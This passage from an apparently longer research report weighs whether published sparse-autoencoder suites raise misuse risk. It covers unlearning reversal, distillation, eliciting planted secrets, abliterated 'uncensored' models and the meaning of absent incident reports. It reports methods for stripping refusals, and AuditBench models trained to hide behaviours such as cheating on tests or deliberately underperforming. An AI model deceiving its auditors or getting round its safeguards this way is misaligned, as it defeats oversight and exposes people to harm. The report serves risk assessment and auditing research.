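If a suite's features locate knowledge well enough to suppress it, they might also help someone restore it. None of the unlearning studies above tested this. In the closest experiment, *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise ten kinds of picture, made them forget one kind with each of 12 unlearning methods, and then tried to restore it using SAE features.

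For eight of the 12 methods, restoration raised accuracy on the forgotten kind above 80 per cent on both sets of pictures, in at least one of the layers tested. Accuracy after unlearning had been zero for most of these eight. The clearest exception was a method that resets and retrains some layers, for which restoration had no effect. Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods hide information without deleting it.

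The test is weaker evidence about what an attacker could do, because the restored feature strengths came from running the original model on the same pictures. An attacker would need the original model to use this procedure, and anyone who has it has no need to repair the edited copy. Restoration also succeeded on a model that its developers had retrained without the forgotten pictures, starting from a general image model. Jang and colleagues attribute this to what the general model had already learned.

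*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) offers some support from very small artificial networks. Restoring a single saved number sometimes made a network recognise a suppressed feature again, but in other cases this kind of change could not recover the feature.

People can recover unlearned knowledge from language models without an SAE. Farrell and colleagues cite work by Arditi and Chughtai, who removed a single direction from the model's activations and recovered a significant fraction of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed. Fine-tuning can also undo unlearning, as noted earlier, so an SAE suite would add risk only if it improved on both methods.

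### Harmful editing compared with ordinary fine-tuning

No available evidence suggests that the suites made harmful editing easier for people who can already fine-tune a model. In the direct comparisons on harmless concepts, LoRA beat unselected features by a wide margin, and carefully selected features roughly matched it. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that their method could help someone bring out dangerous capabilities in an open model, but consider the added risk "insignificant compared to standard finetuning approaches". They did not test this on a harmful task.

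People who cannot fine-tune a model might gain more from published features than people who can. Steering with a labelled feature requires no training run or example answers, so it may suit a beginner whose computer can run the model. But the labels and settings are unreliable, and the beginner could instead download a version of the model with refusal already removed. None of these studies measured how much time or skill each method takes.

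Precision is the other possible advantage. CRISP removed one body of knowledge with less damage to neighbouring subjects than RMU, which is itself a form of fine-tuning. Someone who wanted to plant false information, or covertly weaken a model's knowledge of one subject, would also want to leave everything else intact. No experiment described here compares features with ordinary fine-tuning on such an edit, so CRISP's advantage in a protective task may or may not carry over to a harmful one.

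## Experiments on distillation and capability extraction

Someone with access to a model may want to copy its abilities into another model, find information it has learned but does not disclose, or recover text from its training data. A suite of SAEs could help with each aim, but people can already pursue all three without one.

| Aim | What an SAE could add | Usual method without an SAE |
|---|---|---|
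| Copy abilities into another model | Features that guide the second model's training or show which examples it lacks | Train the second model on the first one's answers |
| Find hidden knowledge or abilities | Features that are active for something the model will not mention | Prompting or fine-tuning |
| Recover training data | Features that signal when the model is reciting memorised text | Generate a lot of text and look for memorised passages |

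### Copying reasoning ability

In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek had already produced this starting model through ordinary distillation, by training a small Qwen model on answers from its large reasoning model, R1.

The method takes reasoning ability from a source model and tries to instil it in a target model. The team ran questions and correct answers, without any worked steps, through the source model and trained an SAE on the activations at one layer. They then froze this SAE and inserted it into the target model, so that the later layers received only its reconstructions. Finally, they fine-tuned the target with LoRA to minimise

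D_KL(ỹ, y)

where y is the target's set of probabilities for the next token without the SAE, ỹ is the same set with the SAE in place, and D_KL measures how far the two differ. The target thus learns to work well with the SAE's features, which the team expected to draw it towards the source's way of reasoning. They removed the SAE after training, so the finished model runs like any other.

Training took about 20 minutes and cost roughly one dollar, including the SAE. Wang and colleagues estimate that this is up to 2,000 times cheaper than reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on six math and science tests for models trained on one of their question sets.

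| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers | 39.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.2 |
| Guided by a ready-made public SAE | 45.0 |
| Guided by an SAE trained on the reinforcement-learned model | 47.4 |
| Guided by an SAE trained on the starting model itself | 48.1 |

In the last row, the source and target were the same model, yet the score was as high as when the SAE came from a model that had already learned to reason better. This makes it doubtful that the SAE copied anything. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already latent in the starting model. If so, Resa provides evidence about bringing out a model's own abilities, but little about moving abilities from one model to another.

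It is also unclear how much the features contribute. The team repeated the procedure with SAEs at 26 layers and got average scores between 45.5 and 49.4 per cent. The best score came from a layer where their search had found no reasoning features. Some of the variation is probably chance, because two of the six tests have only 30 questions each, and one more correct answer on either raises the overall average by more than half a percentage point.

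The comparison with ordinary training is weak too. Fine-tuning on answers alone trains a reasoning model to skip its reasoning, so a drop in score was to be expected. On another question set, the team also fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, the usual way to distil reasoning, and it scored only 33.2 per cent. But much of the starting model's ability came from that kind of training, so a better-tuned attempt would probably have scored much higher.

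The ready-made SAE did worse than the ones the team trained for the purpose, which is the most useful result for judging the risk of a published suite. The method also requires the source and target models to have the same architecture and size, which rules out most pairs that someone might want to use for distillation.

### Choosing training examples with Qwen-Scope

When a weaker model learns from a stronger one's answers, an SAE for the weaker model might show which examples that model still needs. The Qwen team tried a version of this idea in safety training meant to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

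The researchers first looked for safety-related features that a sample of existing training examples never activated. They then had other language models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, write new requests and suitable responses based on descriptions of those features, and kept only the requests that activated the intended feature. The resulting examples covered 99.7 per cent of the target features, while the same number of synthetic examples written without this guidance left many uncovered.

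The table shows how Qwen3-8B behaved after training on different sets of safety examples. Accuracy is the average of the share of harmful requests it refused and the share of harmless requests it answered.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 synthetic, without features | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
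| 4,000 existing and 4,000 synthetic, chosen with features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

Alibaba Cloud advertises an improvement in data efficiency of "approximately 15 times". The figure apparently comes from this experiment, in which 8,000 examples did nearly as well as 120,000. The estimate is rough because accuracy did not rise steadily with the amount of data. The model scored 70.25 per cent with 40,000 existing examples, lower than with 8,000, and did no better with 200,000 than with 120,000.

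The whole improvement came from fewer needless refusals. The model trained with feature-guided examples answered slightly more harmful requests than the one trained on 8,000 existing examples. The features therefore helped the model distinguish more precisely between harmful and harmless requests, but did not make it stricter.

Someone could use the same approach to find gaps in a model's knowledge of chemistry or hacking and then ask a stronger model about those subjects. But learning when to refuse is different from learning a difficult skill. The Qwen team argue that a model learning to refuse already represents harmful concepts and only has to connect them to the right behaviour, whereas a model that lacks a skill may have no feature for it. Their experiment doesn't show whether using features would reduce the number of examples needed to teach a skill.

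### A suite for training a draft model

At least one person outside Alibaba has built a suite to help train another model. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a community release on Hugging Face, is meant for training a draft model, a small model that predicts the next few tokens a large model will write. The large model checks the predictions and keeps those that pass, which is faster than writing every token itself. Training a draft model is a limited form of distillation, since the small model learns to predict the large model's output.

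The publisher trained an SAE for each of the model's 64 layers on 110 million tokens of programming text, about a fifth of what Alibaba used for Qwen-Scope. It uses the features to select which parts of the large model's activations the draft model should receive. In one test, hiding the 1,000 features most closely tied to code reduced acceptance of the draft model's guesses by 18.3 per cent, while hiding random features had almost no effect.

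The selected features evidently help predict the large model's code. The publisher does not report whether a draft model trained on these features beats one trained on the full activations, the comparison that would show what the SAEs add.

This use poses little danger because a draft model of this kind needs the large model to supply activations and check its guesses. It therefore cannot replace the large model, and anyone who uses it must already have the large model's weights. Hugging Face does not track downloads of these files, so there is no public count of how many others have used them.

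### Finding a secret word in Gemma

Researchers test whether SAEs reveal hidden knowledge by training a model to keep a secret and then checking whether an auditor can find it. They aim to catch dishonest models, but someone trying to extract confidential information could use the same methods.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a word game. Each version gave hints about its own secret word without saying it. The word was absent from the training data and the prompts, so the model had to work it out from descriptions.

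The team used one SAE from Gemma Scope and treated its most active features as guesses at the word. They compared this method with the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to an activation partway through the model to see which words it would predict at that point. The logit lens needs access to the model's internals but no SAE. The table shows how often each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts, and how often it was right across all attempts.

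| Method | Access to internals? | Found at least once (%) | Right over all attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | No | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial prompts | No | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| Starting the model's answer for it, before the game | No | 15 | 2 |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns | No | 70 | 57.5 |
| Second model guessing from the hints | No | 95 | 54.5 |
| Logit lens, one guess | Yes | 35 | 16.5 |
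| SAE, one guess | Yes | 35 | 12 |
| Logit lens, five guesses | Yes | 75 | 35 |
| SAE, five guesses | Yes | 55 | 35 |

The SAE did much better than asking the model for its secret word, but a second model that read the first model's hints found nearly every word. Cywiński and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, because a model with a more complicated secret might give less helpful hints. They also point out that the logit lens suits single-word secrets, so an SAE might compare better with it on other kinds.

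### Other kinds of secret

Much the same team then tested more kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). Besides the word game, they trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to tailor advice to the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. They also trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what it meant. Public SAEs existed for both models. A smaller language model acted as the auditor, with each method's output as a clue.

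On ordinary questions, clues from the SAEs and the logit lens usually helped the auditor. In a control test, clues from the activations of the original models, which had no secret, were mostly useless. The SAEs were therefore detecting something about the secrets and not just giving the auditor more to guess from.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the best method was prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model complete it. Prefilling revealed the user's gender and the encoded instruction more than 90 per cent of the time. SAEs also helped reveal these two secrets, but less than prefilling did. Almost no method revealed the secret word, partly because a model can refuse to answer without representing the word internally.

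In an earlier draft, the team had trained some of the models only on conversations related to the secret. This left unusually clear traces in the activations, which made the interpretability methods look more effective than they were. The team later corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat. The first word-game study seems to have used only game conversations, so its success rates for the SAE and the logit lens may be too high.

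SAEs also compete with a newer interpretability method. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. They tested these oracles on the same three kinds of secret. An oracle named the secret word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent.

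The best earlier method in both of those tests was based on the logit lens. SAEs were the best earlier method only in the test on the user's gender, and the oracle beat them there too. Training an oracle took about 10 hours on one high-end GPU for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 90 GPU-hours for Llama 3.3 70B. Karvonen and colleagues tried including SAE features in the oracles' training but left them out because the results were mixed.

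### Hidden behaviour in Llama

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied models that hide more than a single word or fact. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russian interests in policy discussions or cheating on programming tests, and trained the models not to confess. Their main experiments used versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's SAE for that model.

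The auditor was an AI agent that could question a model over many turns and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools had another language model write many varied prompts and did not use the audited model's internals. They raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the SAE gave little benefit on any type of model they tested.

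The SAE did help in individual cases. One model was quietly biased against AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the SAE, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and identified the bias in 8 runs. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with two of the prompt-writing tools.

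Sometimes the SAE provided a good clue that the agent failed to use. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to make better use of such evidence. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best current models, so the results may underestimate what a skilled auditor or attacker could learn from features now.

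All these experiments concern information and habits that researchers added through brief extra training. Secrets that arise in a model's main training may be harder to locate. A model may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing exercise in which auditors could not identify such models from their inputs and outputs alone, which suggests that internal access could matter more in these cases. None of the experiments above tests whether a published suite would help bring out such an ability.

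### Recovering training data

Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include personal details and copyrighted work. An attacker could look for features that are active while a model recites memorised text, then use them to identify passages that are likely to be memorised or to steer the model towards recitation. An experiment would show that this works only if it recovered more genuine passages than ordinary sampling does for the same effort.

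A limited search found no tests of whether published SAE features help recover memorised or private text. Such tests may exist, but this report has no evidence on whether the suites make this attack easier. The closest match, *PrivacyScalpel* (2025), describes changing SAE features to protect personal data.

*AuditBench* provides a little indirect evidence. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When a prompt-writing tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the users it wrote said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what its training conversations were like. The agent then identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs across two versions of the model. None of the tools that used the model's internals, including the SAE, helped with this behaviour. But the prompt-writing tool recovered only a general pattern in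 the training data, which is much easier than recovering exact passages.

SAEs can help someone who already has the training data. Anthropic describes an exercise in which three teams, given a model and its training data, discovered the model's hidden objective by finding the small part of the data responsible for it. One of their techniques was to look for SAE features that were highly active on those texts. An outsider trying to recover unknown training data could not do this, because the technique requires running the SAE on the texts themselves.

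A dictionary can still reveal something about its training data. For example, the crime-related features that Goodfire removed reflected unpleasant conversations in its SAE's training text. Publishing the passages that activate each feature most strongly would reveal more, especially if they came from private data. Alibaba trained the Qwen-Scope SAEs on a sample of its own pretraining data, so publishing passages from that sample would disclose training text without any attack. Nobody appears to have tested whether passages can be recovered from the SAE weights alone.

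### When the source model is already public

Anyone can download Gemma, Llama or Qwen, so nobody needs distillation to obtain their abilities. Distillation is still useful for making a smaller or cheaper model, but anyone doing it can already generate unlimited answers and record the original model's probabilities and activations. A sparse autoencoder suite is trained on those same activations, so it adds no new information about the model and can only make some of the existing information easier to use. Transcoders come closer to copying a model because they imitate part of what a layer computes, but the original layer of an open-weight model is also available.

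The effort saved by using a released suite also looks small. Wang and colleagues spent about a dollar training an SAE that worked better for their purpose than the ready-made one, although training one for a large model would cost much more. People looking for hidden knowledge in an open-weight model can use prefilling, fine-tuning or the logit lens, none of which needs a suite. In the experiments on planted secrets, an SAE was sometimes the best existing way to read a model's internals, but never the best way overall to find the secret.

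People can already distil a closed model into an open-weight one by training on the closed model's answers. Qwen's method of choosing examples requires an SAE only for the model that is learning, so a suite for an open-weight model could reduce how many questions someone has to ask the closed model, even if its developer has published nothing about its internals. A saving close to Alibaba's figure of 15 times would make this copying cheaper and perhaps harder for the developer to notice. But that figure comes from teaching a model when to refuse, and these experiments did not test the transfer of a dangerous skill.

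## Observed use of the suites and the record of reported harm

Outside research papers, the main public evidence of the suites' use is the download counts on Hugging Face, where all the developers published their files. The counts are small and have large gaps.

### Downloads

| Release and source | Date of figure | Downloads in the previous month | Likes from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, He and colleagues | November 2024 | Not tracked | No figure |
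| SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire | April 2025 | 5 | No figure |
| SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire | June 2026 | 55 | 39 |
| SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire | June 2026 | 64 | 43 |
| SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire | August 2026 | 58 | No figure |
| Gemma Scope 2, main page, McDougall and colleagues | March 2026 | No figure | 70 |
| Qwen-Scope, one of its 14 sets, Qwen | May 2026 | 168 | No figure |

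The first Gemma Scope is missing from the table. Lieberum and colleagues split it across nine Hugging Face repositories, and the landing page that links to them shows no download figure.

Monthly downloads of Goodfire's larger SAE rose from 5 to 55 in fourteen months, but a single project could account for an increase this small. The language models themselves have far more users. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* reported that developers had also published more than 100,000 variants of Gemma.

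Download counts measure requests for files, not the number of users. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files in each repository, usually a configuration file, including requests for information about a file that don't download it. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, points out that a user who starts a fresh rented computer may download the same files again. One researcher can therefore account for many downloads. Someone who keeps a copy may use it for years and be counted once, and copies from other sites are not counted.

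### Research, teaching and Neuronpedia

A limited search found no citation counts for the suites, but the studies described in earlier sections give a rough idea of their use in research. At least eleven of these studies used Gemma Scope, while only a few used each of the other suites. These proportions may not hold for research in general, because Gemma Scope has been available longest and the studies were selected for their relevance to misuse.

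Gemma Scope is also used for teaching. Google DeepMind said when it announced the second suite that ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, would replace the 2024 SAEs in its exercises with the new ones. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*, a documentation page for the standard software library SAELens, lists the Qwen-Scope SAEs for that model among those the library can load.

Decode Research also runs Neuronpedia, a site where people can use several suites without downloading anything. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes a free service for searching features, testing them on one's own text and steering models, with no setup or graphics processor required. The site hosts He and colleagues' Llama Scope. McDougall and colleagues used the site for a public demonstration of safety-relevant features in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. Some functions aren't available for every model.

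In November 2025 Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B, its largest model up to then, with Goodfire's SAE. *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, a Neuronpedia newsletter, says this was "by popular demand" and just in time for authors to answer their reviewers at the ICLR conference, so much of the demand evidently came from academics. Neuronpedia enabled steering for the model on 22 November, so users had a free alternative by the time Goodfire retired its own service.

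Access through Neuronpedia matters for marginal risk because it lets a beginner steer a 70-billion-parameter model, which is too large to run on most home computers. But the same beginner could instead buy access to a model with its safeguards already removed. At least one company sells this, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the security company 10a Labs.

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) forbids illegal use but adds, "We're not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". The site stores steering results to show them again quickly, and other visitors cannot browse them unless the user shares a link. Its operators may therefore hold evidence about misuse that outsiders cannot examine. The terms don't mention routine checks of these results.

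Even Neuronpedia's operators see only part of the use, because anyone can now run a private copy of the site with a model of their choice. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code in March 2025, along with more than 4 terabytes of data, including over 60 million features from 11 models. Johnny Lin, the site's main contributor, mentions that a few changes to the steering page were enough to build a red-teaming prototype, which could easily have been extended to topics such as deception and violence.

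### How people remove safeguards in practice

Far more is known about "uncensored" models, which are open-weight models that no longer refuse harmful requests, usually because someone has altered them. Several groups have counted them on Hugging Face.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from about 1,200 known examples and used the links between models and training data to find more. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". 10a Labs combined a keyword search with a complete crawl of the most productive accounts, then had GPT-5 sort the results. Alice (2026), another security company, counted models tagged "abliterated". WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report on the local station's website, gives a later figure for the same group.

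| Source | Date | Count | What it includes | Methods named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Li and colleagues | August 2025 | 11,598 | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | Fine-tuning, abliteration, merging, compression |
| Sokhansanj | October 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories that match the search words | Fine-tuning, abliteration, merging |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 harmful datasets | Fine-tuning, abliteration, merging |
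| Alice | April 2026 | Over 4,800 | Models with the tag "abliterated" | Abliteration |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models | Abliteration |

Abliteration is the popular name for permanently removing the refusal direction from a model. Merging combines the weights of several models, and compression makes a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Compression helps spread models that have already lost their safeguards, but it does not remove safeguards by itself.

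The totals differ mainly because the groups counted different things. Lin and colleagues counted Mistral 7B, a base model that its developer released without safeguards. It is their most downloaded example, but its more than 19 million downloads do not measure demand for models that someone has altered. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement.

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models on unsafe requests and found an average harmful compliance rate of 80.0 per cent, against 19.2 per cent for unmodified models. Smaller models sometimes matched the rate of much larger ones.

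Abliteration has become the most common method, according to research that WYSU cites from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Hugging Face had about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and ten times as many by May 2026. Much of the recent growth comes from Heretic, a program released in late 2025 that automates abliteration. 10a Labs estimate that people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month afterwards. Heretic accounted for 54 per cent of new uncensored models in early 2026.

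Interpretability research contributed to this growth. Abliteration builds on the discovery of the refusal direction, and before Heretic many people did it with TransformerLens, a library for studying model internals. A simple method spread, along with the code to apply it, but none of the surveys lists a published suite as part of the process.

*OBLITERATUS*, a toolkit for removing refusals, does however list SAE decomposition as one of several ways to locate refusal in a model. The other ways do not need an SAE. The toolkit's description does not make clear whether it uses published suites or trains its own SAEs, and there is no public figure for how many people choose this option. The developers invite users to contribute anonymous results to a shared dataset that compares methods, which could eventually show whether the SAE option is popular or works better than the others.

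The existing counts could miss other uses of SAEs among models whose descriptions don't identify the method or tool used. 10a Labs could not identify the method behind 21 per cent of the original models, or roughly 730 of them. Another 17 per cent were clearly abliterated, but with an unknown tool.

People who alter models had plenty of opportunity to use the suites. Llama, Gemma and Qwen together account for roughly 70 per cent of the uncensored repositories, based on 10a Labs' percentages. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which the public suites cover well, make up 41 per cent of all entries.

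Most people who want an uncensored model can download one that somebody else has altered, without removing the safeguards themselves. 10a Labs found that other accounts repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, and that three accounts produced 52 per cent of the compressed copies. It also found that new applications using uncensored models appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, at a rate of about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before Heretic and coincided with the spread of Ollama, a program that makes downloaded models easy to run. The developers of these applications seem to care more about convenience than about how the safeguards were removed.

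The abliterated models that Alice counted had more than 3.5 million downloads in total, an average of about 730 each. One of Goodfire's SAEs would take about a year to reach 730 downloads at its mid-2026 rate. A single SAE is therefore not much less popular than an average abliterated model, but there are thousands of abliterated models, and a few of them get most of the downloads.

### Searching for reports of harm

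The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. On 6 December 2026, a web search for "AI Incident Database sparse autoencoder feature steering incident" returned no case of someone misusing an SAE.

This was one query in a general search engine, and it found no case. The query did not include the word "transcoder", and the search did not cover the database's own entries, the full texts of the 2025 and 2026 threat reports from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, or the International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by the British government. The search therefore does not show whether any of these records mentions SAEs, transcoders or feature steering, and its result is much weaker than a finding that they contain no case.

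The summaries of Google's reports give an idea of the misuse its investigators see. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active operations. In February 2026, the group reported that AI was speeding up reconnaissance, malware development and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). By May 2026, it was describing attackers' use of generative models as "industrial-scale".

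Google has reported one of the four kinds of misuse considered earlier, distillation. *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) says the company had seen and countered frequent model extraction attacks, in which outsiders try to copy a model's abilities, from companies and other private-sector bodies around the world. Google describes extraction as a form of corporate espionage. It had not seen direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups, the well-resourced hackers who often work for states. Google's public suites cover Gemma but not its closed model, Gemini, so people trying to copy Gemini had no published Google suite for it.

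The known cases of jailbreaking with features are demonstrations. For instance, Korznikov and colleagues were testing the safeguards of Goodfire's hosted service when they obtained harmful answers from it, and there was no victim. An incident record would need a person or organisation that suffered harm, and evidence that someone used an SAE to cause it.

There is evidence that uncensored models in general have been misused outside the laboratory. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on such models, with services that included help with hacking and malicious code. Some of the erotic role-play they found involved child sexual abuse material. They also found 32 related listings on three underground forums, where experienced users taught beginners. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications in its survey as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The classification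 describes what an application is for, and doesn't establish that anyone used it against a victim.

WYSU also reports that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack with explosives, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone who wanted to make scam calls. The claim is unverified, and the recommendation doesn't show that anyone used the tool. The report also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks, so the number of uncensored models is a poor measure of harm. It doesn't mention an SAE in any of these cases.

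### Why misuse on private computers rarely enters the record

Hadley (2026), who directs Tech Against Terrorism, notes in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can see who is using it and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it. Meta and Goodfire cannot see who runs Llama and an SAE on a private computer, or for what.

Almost all use of uncensored models seems to be private. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many hosts. Investigators therefore learn about misuse mostly from what people choose to post, such as code on GitHub, models on Hugging Face and messages on forums. These sources don't cover people who alter a model for personal use and post nothing about it.

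If a criminal harmed someone with a steered model, the victim would see a fraudulent message or a piece of malware, neither of which shows which model wrote it. Google's May 2026 report draws on investigations of security breaches as well as on Gemini, so Google might find the malware. To connect it with an SAE, Google would probably also need the criminal's computer or an account of how the criminal worked. Steering makes this harder because once the criminal deletes the program that applied it, only the ordinary public version of the model remains on the computer.

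Investigators also have little reason to find out how a criminal got past a model's refusals. Police and security companies usually care more that a model helped with a crime than whether the criminal used a prompt, abliteration or a sparse autoencoder feature. A report might record only that the criminal used an uncensored model.

Records are incomplete even where companies can monitor their own systems. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases in which AI agents misbehaved, relies mostly on public reporting. It warns that there may have been much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or did not notice.

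## What a lack of reported harm can establish

The search for incidents found no report of anyone using an SAE to cause harm. This could mean that nobody has misused a suite, that somebody has and nobody noticed, or that investigators noticed the harm but did not trace it to the suite. The strength of the lack of reports as evidence of safety depends on how likely a report would have been if the suites were dangerous.

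### The probability of a report

Suppose that a suite does add material risk. The chance r that someone reports a case is then

r = P(misuse happens) × P(someone notices it) × P(someone traces it to the suite)

where each probability assumes that the previous step has occurred. Let p be a person's belief, before looking for reports, that the suite adds material risk. If a suite that adds no risk never leads to a report, Bayes' theorem gives the belief after finding none:

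P(material risk | no report) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

The table starts from a belief of 20 per cent. All its numbers are illustrative, and none comes from data on suites.

| Assumption | Misuse happens | Someone notices | Someone traces it | Chance of a report (r) | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor detection | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% | 19.8% |
| Good detection | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | about 50% | 11.0% |

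If detection is poor, a lack of reports is almost certain whether or not the suite is dangerous, so it barely changes the belief that the suite is dangerous. With good detection, it nearly halves that belief, to about one chance in nine. Lowering the belief to 5 per cent would require r to be about 79 per cent. If the search finds only half of the existing reports, finding none lowers the belief only to 15.8 per cent, even with good detection.

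Medical studies have measured how often people report harm they have seen. A Canadian study, cited in the review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, counted 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe drug reaction, over six years. The national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 per cent of them. Hospital staff can see such a reaction and usually find out which drugs the patient took. A scam victim has no such evidence about the model behind the scam, so the row for poor detection is probably closer to the truth for suites.

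Yet 4 per cent of 674 is still about 27 reports, so a lack of reports is better evidence against widespread misuse than against rare misuse. If each case of misuse has a 2 per cent chance of ending in a traced report (0.2 × 0.1), the chance that n cases produce no traced report is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82 per cent for 10 cases, 13 per cent for 100 and about 5 per cent for 150. This calculation assumes that cases come to light independently, which may be wrong. If investigators never ask how a criminal got past a model's refusals, for example, they will miss all 150 cases for the same reason.

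*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a rule for studies that find no harm. If none of n patients suffers a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 300 patients, the limit is 1 per cent. The guide also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly and for how long the study looked for harm. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries, where finding none in a survey of 99 per cent of a population is much stronger evidence than finding none in a survey of 10 per cent. Nobody can apply the 3/n rule to open sparse autoencoder suites, because nobody knows how many people use them or tracks what those people do.

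### Cheaper methods as an explanation for silence

Attackers may also ignore the suites because they have easier methods. A person with the weights of Llama or Gemma can remove the refusal direction, fine-tune the model, or download a copy that somebody else has already altered. Low use would then show that a suite has low marginal value to an attacker, but not that it has a low hazard, meaning the harm people could do with it if they had no easier method.

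Kapoor and colleagues' framework for open models helps to distinguish these. They apply it to one kind of misuse at a time, and the table applies it to jailbreaking, the kind that researchers have tested most.

| Step | Applied to jailbreaking with a suite for an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone runs a chat model privately and uses features to stop it refusing requests for help with a crime |
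| Existing risk | High: thousands of altered models are available, and methods for making more are free |
| Existing defences | Weak inside the model, since the user controls it; spam filters, security software and policing still work outside it |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Features weaken refusal, but no experiment shows them beating the refusal direction |
| Ease of defence | Publishers cannot recall a suite, and filtering it did not prevent jailbreaks; defences against other altered models should also work here |
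| Uncertainties and assumptions | No direct comparison with fine-tuning; only small models tested; assumes that the cheaper methods keep working |

On this analysis, the marginal risk is low, based on the wide choice of existing methods and the experiments. The lack of incident reports adds little. As another illustration, suppose that experimental results as unimpressive as those so far would occur 30 per cent of the time if a suite added material risk, and 90 per cent of the time if it did not. Such results would lower a 20 per cent belief that the suite adds material risk to 7.7 per cent, a larger drop than the lack of incident reports would produce even with good detection.

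The conclusion is weaker for other kinds of misuse. For example, nobody has compared features with ordinary fine-tuning as ways to plant false information without other visible changes, so there is no evidence for the fourth step in that case. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete analysis cannot by itself demonstrate an increase in risk, though this does not mean that the earlier study was flawed. By the same reasoning, an incomplete analysis cannot demonstrate safety either.

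### Criticism of marginal-risk analysis

One objection is that small risks can accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which each release adds only slightly to the risk from earlier ones but the total becomes unacceptable. It recommends first setting a tolerable level of risk, then measuring each addition against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning and says marginal risk is complex to estimate in practice because a release's effects depend on its context. Suites fit this pattern, since the next one for Qwen3 will seem to add little partly because Qwen-Scope is already public.

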